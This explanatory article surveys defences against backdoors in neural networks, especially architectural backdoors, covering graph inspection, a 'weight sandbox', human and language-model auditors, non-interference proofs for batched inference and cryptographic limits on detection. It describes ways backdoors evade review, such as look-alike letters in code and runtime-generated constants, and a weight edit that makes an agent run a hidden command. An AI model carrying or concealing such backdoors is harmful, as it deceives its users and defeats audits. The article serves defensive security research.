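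Neural Cleanse uses gradient descent to search for a small patch that pushes many pictures into one class. In a BadNets network, a patch that partly resembles the trigger usually has part of its effect, so the search can improve it step by step. A detector built from exact logic gates outputs 0 until every bit is right, so a nearly correct patch does no better than a blank one and gives the search no gradient to follow. A random guess at a 216-bit trigger succeeds about once in 10⁶⁵ attempts.

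The search also assumes that the backdoor pushes inputs toward a particular class. If the trigger instead sets every class score to 0, the tool has no target class to find. The checkerboard detector of 2022 should be easier to find because it uses smooth functions, which have a slope.

### Following the raw input

Langford and colleagues recommend inspecting only the parts of a network where an attacker could know what the numbers mean. These are the blocks that handle the raw input, the final output or the output of frozen layers, and a typical network has few of them. The defender traces these values and checks that nothing interferes with them on the way to the first trainable layer.

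This shortens the search considerably, but it protects only users who train the network themselves. The batch backdoor for language models reads keys inside the first attention layer, because its attacker already has the trained weights. A user who downloads a complete model must also inspect the inner layers.

Whether an architectural backdoor is visible can depend on the viewing tool. Netron, a program that draws computation graphs, shows fixed operations, but torchviz shows only components with adjustable parameters and so hides most architectural backdoors. The standard summary of a PyTorch model can hide them too. Langford and colleagues built a small classifier with a backdoor in its code, and the summary listed only the ordinary layers. They advise checking the compiled graph after all optimisation, since a dishonest compiler could add a backdoor at that stage. But some harmless graphs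 look much like backdoors to them, including part of YOLOv5, a popular network for finding objects in pictures.

A reviewer can also look for comparisons with fixed numbers, such as the batch backdoor's test of whether a sum lies between two constants. But a backdoor's trigger detector can produce constants while running, for example by subtracting a number from itself to get 0. Architectures without backdoors also contain many unexplained constants. The definition of MobileNetV3, a compact image classifier, consists largely of hard-coded numbers that its designers chose for speed and accuracy.

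Banning particular operations would not help much, because the number of ways to build a logic gate grows exponentially with the number of operations allowed. Langford and colleagues suggest banning long sequences of fixed functions instead, with exceptions for known harmless ones such as Mish, an activation function made of several simpler functions. They would also ban networks that generate the weights of other networks, because these make a backdoor very hard to locate.

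### Distorting the trigger

A user can leave the detector in place and change its input. Langford and colleagues put one small trainable layer in front of the suspect network and another behind it, a design they call a weight sandbox. The front layer replaces each pixel's three colour values with mixtures of them, using the same weights for every pixel.

For a black-and-white picture, the front layer might compute

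x′ = 0.8·x + 0.1

so that white changes from 1 to 0.9 and black from 0 to 0.1. A detector that requires exactly 1 and 0 no longer responds to the checkerboard. To produce those values, the attacker would need pixels of 1.125 and −0.125, which no valid picture contains. But a detector that only checks whether each pixel is lighter or darker than mid-grey would still respond.

With other weights, a new trigger can still activate the backdoor. If the layer computes 1.25·x − 0.125, a checkerboard with values of 0.9 and 0.1 reaches the detector as pure white and black. Langford and colleagues accept that the backdoor remains in the network but argue that the attacker no longer knows how to activate it. But an attacker who obtained the user's trained weights could calculate the new trigger.

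Clean training doesn't train the front layer to disable the backdoor, since the training pictures never contain the trigger. The layer offers protection because the attacker couldn't predict its weights. If the user initialized the layer to pass pictures through unchanged, and training barely altered it, the original trigger would still work.

The layer after the network interferes with targeted attacks. Suppose it computes B·s + b from the suspect network's scores s. If the trigger replaces those scores with a fixed list c, the user sees B·c + b, and the attacker can't tell in advance which class that favours. An untargeted backdoor that sets s to 0 still makes the output b for every triggered picture, so only the layer before the network can stop it.

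Langford and colleagues tested the sandbox on their own backdoors but give no figures. In one passage they report that it effectively disrupts the backdoors while preserving accuracy, but elsewhere they describe a minor loss of accuracy and a backdoor that is only partially disabled. They do not report testing it against an attacker who expected the sandbox and built a more tolerant detector.

The front layer doesn't transfer easily to text because token numbers are only labels, and multiplying one by 0.8 would give a meaningless result. A user who trains from scratch could instead shuffle the numbering of the vocabulary, which would disable a detector that looks for particular numbers. A user who keeps the trained weights would have to restore the original order before the embedding table, and the detector could be located at that point.

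### What human reviewers noticed

Langford and colleagues also tested whether people can find architectural backdoors by reading code. They recruited 11 people from one university's computer science department: five undergraduates, five doctoral students and one graduate. The researchers put backdoors designed to be hard to spot into six well-known image architectures.

In one part of the study, participants did not know that any architecture might contain a backdoor. They compared pairs of architectures, with a minute to read each, and chose the one they preferred. When only one of the pair had a backdoor, they chose the backdoored architecture 33% of the time. They mostly cited simplicity, coding style or familiarity as reasons for their choices, and the few who noticed the backdoor code dismissed it.

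In the other part, the researchers warned participants about backdoors and gave them two minutes to find suspicious components in each architecture. The published results for the six backdoored architectures are:

| Architecture | Reviews | Backdoor identified |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1 | 0 |
| ConvNeXt | 6 | 4 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 5 | 4 |
| GoogLeNet | 8 | 1 |
| MobileNetV2 | 4 | 1 |
| Swin Transformer | 6 | 1 |

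The rows add up to 11 of 30, or 37%, which matches the percentage the researchers report. But their printed total is 10, and their text gives 10 out of 55. The 55 includes 25 reviews of architectures without a backdoor, so 30 is the right denominator.

Participants found the backdoor in eight of the 11 reviews of ConvNeXt and EfficientNetV2, but in only three of the 19 reviews of other architectures. The GoogLeNet backdoor reads only the network's output, so a reviewer who followed the raw input would have missed it. In the Swin Transformer, the researchers had replaced some letters in variable names with identical-looking letters from other alphabets. The code editor displayed a warning about these letters, but only one of six participants found the backdoor.

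Participants also suspected harmless code in 10 of the 25 reviews of clean architectures. Across the whole study, the harmless code they suspected most often was a passage that downloads trained weights from a link, followed by one that rescales the input with fixed numbers. The researchers report a "misidentification rate" of 74% without explaining it. The figure fits their printed totals if it means the share of all suspicions that were wrong, since 29 were false and 10 were correct. Participants were also unsure about half of the backdoors they identified correctly.

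Langford and colleagues call these results anecdotal because the sample was too small for statistical conclusions. The participants also had far less time than a professional audit would allow. The study gives reasonable evidence that a quick look at the code is a poor safeguard, but little evidence about what a trained reviewer could find in a day with the computation graph.

### What AI auditors noticed

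On 21 January 2024, the same researchers gave the six backdoored architectures to two free chatbots, GPT-3.5 and Google's Bard, both now long out of date. GPT-3.5 identified none of the backdoors, although it noticed the strange letters in the Swin Transformer and suggested a typing error. When the researchers asked whether anything looked suspicious, Bard explicitly identified the backdoor in half the cases. Both chatbots also flagged harmless components, including several in two clean architectures. Only Bard outperformed humans, although the paper's abstract concludes that language models in general do.

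More recent tests use much stronger models, but they examine altered weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced research towards a practical scanner for models whose weights anyone can download. According to The Hacker News (2026), the research identified three signs that a model has hidden behaviour embedded in its weights during training. The article treats tampering with a model's code as a separate problem.

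In *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), Zeng, Severi and colleagues, all at Microsoft, tested two current models as auditors. The researchers had developed an attack called Lazarus, which edits fewer than ten rarely active neurons to make an AI agent run a hidden command. They gave each auditor 114 edited models and 103 clean ones, one at a time, with a two-hour limit for each. The auditor could inspect the weights and run the model, but had no original for comparison and no hint about the trigger.

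| Auditor and model type | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, edited | 72.8% | 0% | 27.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, clean | 1.0% | 0% | 99.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, edited | 56.1% | 41.2% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, clean | 1.9% | 93.2% | 4.9% |

Both auditors rarely accused a clean model, so an accusation was strong evidence of an edit. A clean verdict was much weaker evidence that a model was unedited. Claude Opus 5.5 judged 47 of the edited models clean, and it gave that verdict about 2.3 times as often for clean models as for edited ones. GPT-6 Astra failed to reach a decision 3.6 times as often for clean models as for edited ones, so in this test, no decision from Astra was better evidence that a model was clean than a clean verdict from Opus.

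Zeng and colleagues also trained a simple statistical detector on five features of the weights. In the test set, it flagged 32 of 35 edited models and three of 31 clean ones. If one in every 1,000 models on a public site had such an edit, a detector with these rates would raise more than 100 false alarms for each edited model it found. All the edited models were variants of three base models and used the same type of attack, so the rates could be worse for a different attack.

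The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) also had trouble with clean models. It labelled four of five backdoored models correctly. It labelled the fifth only "suspicious", the same label it gave all 17 clean models. Such a tool can help an investigator who already has a reason to suspect a model, but it can't identify which models are safe.

In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood of the security company Exabeam adds that catching experimental edits doesn't show that a scanner can reliably detect those of an attacker who designs around it. These tests also don't measure how well current models would find a detector in a computation graph. That may be easier than finding one in a table of weights, because a graph is more like ordinary program code, but the 2024 chatbot results are too old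 to show whether it is.

### Comparing a model with its original

In Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a Lazarus researcher at Microsoft Research, says that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe". He thinks reliable detection requires comparing a model's weights with the unmodified originals. Ordinary fine-tuning makes small changes to many weights, while Lazarus makes large changes to a few.

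Comparing only the weights would miss a perfect architectural backdoor, because training produces identical weights with and without it. A user also has to compare the computation graphs and account for every added operation.

The comparison needs one specific trusted version. The name "ResNet-18" is not precise enough, because several slightly different versions circulate. Converting a model to another format or optimising it for a particular chip also changes the graph, even if nobody has tampered with it. A defender could convert the trusted original with the same software and compare the two results, but a backdoor added by the conversion software would appear in both.

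Because the weights are identical, the user should also be able to remove such a backdoor by loading the downloaded weights into a clean definition of the architecture from a trusted source. If the detector was perfect, the resulting network gives the same answers on clean inputs. If it was imperfect, the weights may have adapted to its small outputs, and some accuracy could be lost. Users usually do the opposite with a suspect model, keeping the architecture and discarding the weights. Replacing the architecture can't remove a backdoor from the weights, and it doesn't help when the supplier's architecture is new and nobody else has a trusted copy.

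Langford and colleagues conclude that the only real assurance is a complete record of where every part of a model came from, including its architecture and the tools that processed it. They draw on a 1984 argument by the computer scientist Ken Thompson that inspecting a program's code is not enough if the compiler may have been tampered with. A signed record can prove who supplied a model and that nobody has changed it since, but, as Zeng and colleagues point out, it can't prove that the model was safe when it was signed.

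### A proof that users cannot affect one another

For the backdoors that steal or alter other users' answers, there is a defence with a mathematical guarantee. Küchler and colleagues built a program that checks a model's computation graph for non-interference, which means that each user's output depends only on that user's input. For two users in a batch, with inputs x1 and x2, the first user's output y1 must satisfy

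y1(x1, x2) = y1(x1, x2′)

for every x1 and every pair of alternatives x2 and x2′. The same must hold for the other user with the roles reversed.

Testing can't establish this, because there are too many possible inputs. The checker instead attaches a label to every number in the graph. Numbers from the first user's input start with the pair (1, 1) and those from the second user's with (2, 2). The pair records the lowest and highest user whose data could have influenced the number. When an operation combines numbers labelled (a, b) and (c, d), the result receives

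(min(a, c), max(b, d))

The weights have a neutral label, so combining a weight with a user's number leaves that number's label unchanged. Combining a number from each user gives the label (1, 2), and no later operation can undo this, since the minimum never rises and the maximum never falls. The model passes if every number in the first user's output has the label (1, 1) and every number in the second user's has (2, 2). Each label takes the same amount of memory however many users share the batch.

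In the read attack, the attacker's output includes the term d·f(x2), where d is the detector's result. The output therefore has the label (1, 2) even if d is 0 on every input tested, so the checker finds the backdoor without knowing the trigger. The checker also finds the steering attack, in which only the detector's yes-or-no result passes from the attacker's request to the victim's.

The method can reject safe models. For example, x1 + x2 − x2 always equals x1, but the method labels it (1, 2). A pass is more informative than a rejection because it rules out every influence between users that the graph could carry.

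The proof covers one fixed set of input sizes at a time, so a backdoor that activates only for longer prompts could go undetected unless the defender checks those sizes too. The program works on ONNX graphs and needs a rule for every operation in them. The proof doesn't cover leaks through timing, and it assumes that the server and the compiler behave correctly.

The checker also can't detect a backdoor that affects only the sender's own output. Langford and colleagues' construction computes y1 = f(x1)·(1 − d(x1)), which doesn't use x2, so its label is (1, 1) and the model passes. The checker can apply a clear rule for non-interference because one user's data should never reach another user's answer. No such rule separates a trigger from the rest of the sender's input, since all of that input may legitimately affect the answer. A certificate of safe batching therefore doesn't rule out any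 of the image backdoors of 2022 and 2024.

Küchler and colleagues ran the checker on 1,680 model files from 519 collections in the ONNX Community section of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They proved that 361 files were free of leaks for the input sizes they checked, and found leaks in 269. They don't say what happened to the other 1,050, but a file could drop out at several earlier stages of the analysis, for example if its sizes weren't fixed or the checker had no rule for one of its operations. The checker took less than 30 minutes on even the most complex models.

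The leaks came from dynamic quantization, a standard operation that saves memory by rounding numbers to 256 levels. It spaces the levels between the smallest and largest values in the whole batch, so one user's data can slightly change another's calculation. Suppose one user's values range from 0 to 1. If that user is alone in the batch, the levels are 1/255 apart and 0.4 stays exactly 0.4. If another user's request contains the value 10, the levels are 10/255 apart and 0.4 becomes about 0.392. Küchler and colleagues consider the leak unintended and potentially difficult to exploit.

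### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Cryptography limits what testing can achieve. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser and colleagues use digital signatures as triggers. Only someone with a secret key can produce a valid signature for a message, but anyone with the matching public key can verify it. The altered model treats one part of its input as a message and another as its signature, and changes its answer only if the signature is valid.

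Anyone who found an input on which the altered model differs from the original would have forged a signature. If secure signature schemes exist, as nearly all cryptographers believe, no efficient test based only on submitting inputs and observing outputs can distinguish the two models. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help an outsider make new ones.

Verifying a signature is a fixed calculation on bits, so logic gates without weights could in principle perform it inside an architecture. Such a backdoor would survive retraining, and testing would not reveal it. But a reviewer who read the graph would find a large block of logic that serves no purpose in an image classifier, and could delete it without discovering the secret key.

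*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* describes a backdoor for classifiers with random cosine features that is hard to find even with full access to the model, because it is hidden in numbers that would look random in a clean model too. An operation added to a published architecture stands out when the model's graph is compared with the published one, so this result doesn't show that an added trigger detector can escape such a comparison.

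*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) examines which kinds of function a defender can protect. In their model, an attacker receives a function and a randomly chosen trigger, and must change the function's output on the trigger while leaving it the same on almost all other inputs. The defender sees the function and one input, and must decide whether that input is the trigger.

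If a class of functions can be learned efficiently, it can also be defended efficiently. Roughly, the defender can label random inputs with the suspect function, train new functions on them, and check whether the new functions agree with the suspect one on the input being tested. A rare trigger is unlikely to appear among the random inputs, so the new functions tend to give the answer the function gave before the backdoor was added. Without limits on computing time, whether defence is possible depends mainly on how flexible the class is, much as it does for learning.

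Small decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input, are easier to defend than to learn. To change the answer for only a tiny share of inputs, the attacker needs many questions, which puts the trigger on an unusually long branch. A defender can notice when an input follows such a branch. A trigger detector made of logic gates has a similar weakness, because it needs a long chain of checks to recognise a trigger that is rare in clean data.

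Christiano and colleagues prove that the defence fails for the class of all circuits of reasonable size. Their proof uses indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic method for rewriting programs so that if two programs have the same size and compute the same function, nobody can efficiently tell their rewritten versions apart. Existing versions of the method are far too slow for real neural networks, but if the cryptographic assumptions hold, the theorem still rules out a defence that works for every possible computation graph.

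For architectures, the main difficulty is the choice of function class. A user who insists on a simple, known architecture limits what an attacker can hide in it. An attacker who supplies the architecture also chooses the class, and can make it very large by using fixed logic gates freely. The positive results also assume a random trigger, but a real attacker can choose one that suits the architecture.

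### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender who can't detect a backdoor may still be able to make it harmless. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows how to do this when the correct answers follow a sufficiently simple rule. The methods use only the model's outputs, so they apply whether the backdoor is in the weights or the architecture.

Linear rules give the clearest example. Suppose the correct answer is 2·x1, and the model h is right everywhere except on the exact trigger (0, 1), where it outputs 5. Instead of asking for h(0, 1), the defender draws a random input r and computes

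h((0, 1) + r) − h(r)

Both inputs look random, so they almost certainly miss the trigger. The result is 2·r1 − 2·r1 = 0, which is correct. If the model occasionally makes mistakes on other inputs, the defender can repeat the calculation with different random inputs and combine the results.

The method needs a model that is right on nearly all the random inputs, not just on clean data. The earlier small model with the fixed connection does not meet this condition. Its output is 2·x1 + 5·x2, which is correct on clean data only because x2 is always 0 there. The same calculation gives 5, so the backdoor remains.

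Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues extend this approach to rules that are close to polynomials. They also show how to replace the whole model when the correct rule consists mainly of a few strong waves. The defender uses the model's answers to identify those waves, then builds a new function from them. Nobody knows such a rule for recognising faces or answering questions, so these guarantees don't apply to the image classifiers and language models that attackers have targeted. The guarantees rest on assumptions about the task itself, which helps the defender because an attacker who changes the architecture can't change the correct answers.

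### Evidence from real use

Microsoft told Help Net Security that it had not observed attackers using Lazarus, which is one way of editing weights. The statement does not cover architectural backdoors.

The scan by Küchler and colleagues gives some direct evidence about architectures in circulation. They traced the leaks they found to dynamic quantization, an ordinary memory-saving feature, and report no planted backdoor among them. But they examined only one section of one site and reached a verdict on fewer than half of the files. They could also detect only interference between users, so a classifier with a hidden checkerboard detector would have passed.

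Attackers have already used some of the routes that could deliver an altered architecture to a user. Langford and colleagues mention that in late 2022, a compromised software component forced many users of PyTorch's preview version to reinstall it. They also describe attackers who registered abandoned model names on Hugging Face, so that programs requesting the old model by name would receive a different one. Neither incident involved an architectural backdoor, but a user whose program downloads a model automatically may never look at its computation graph.
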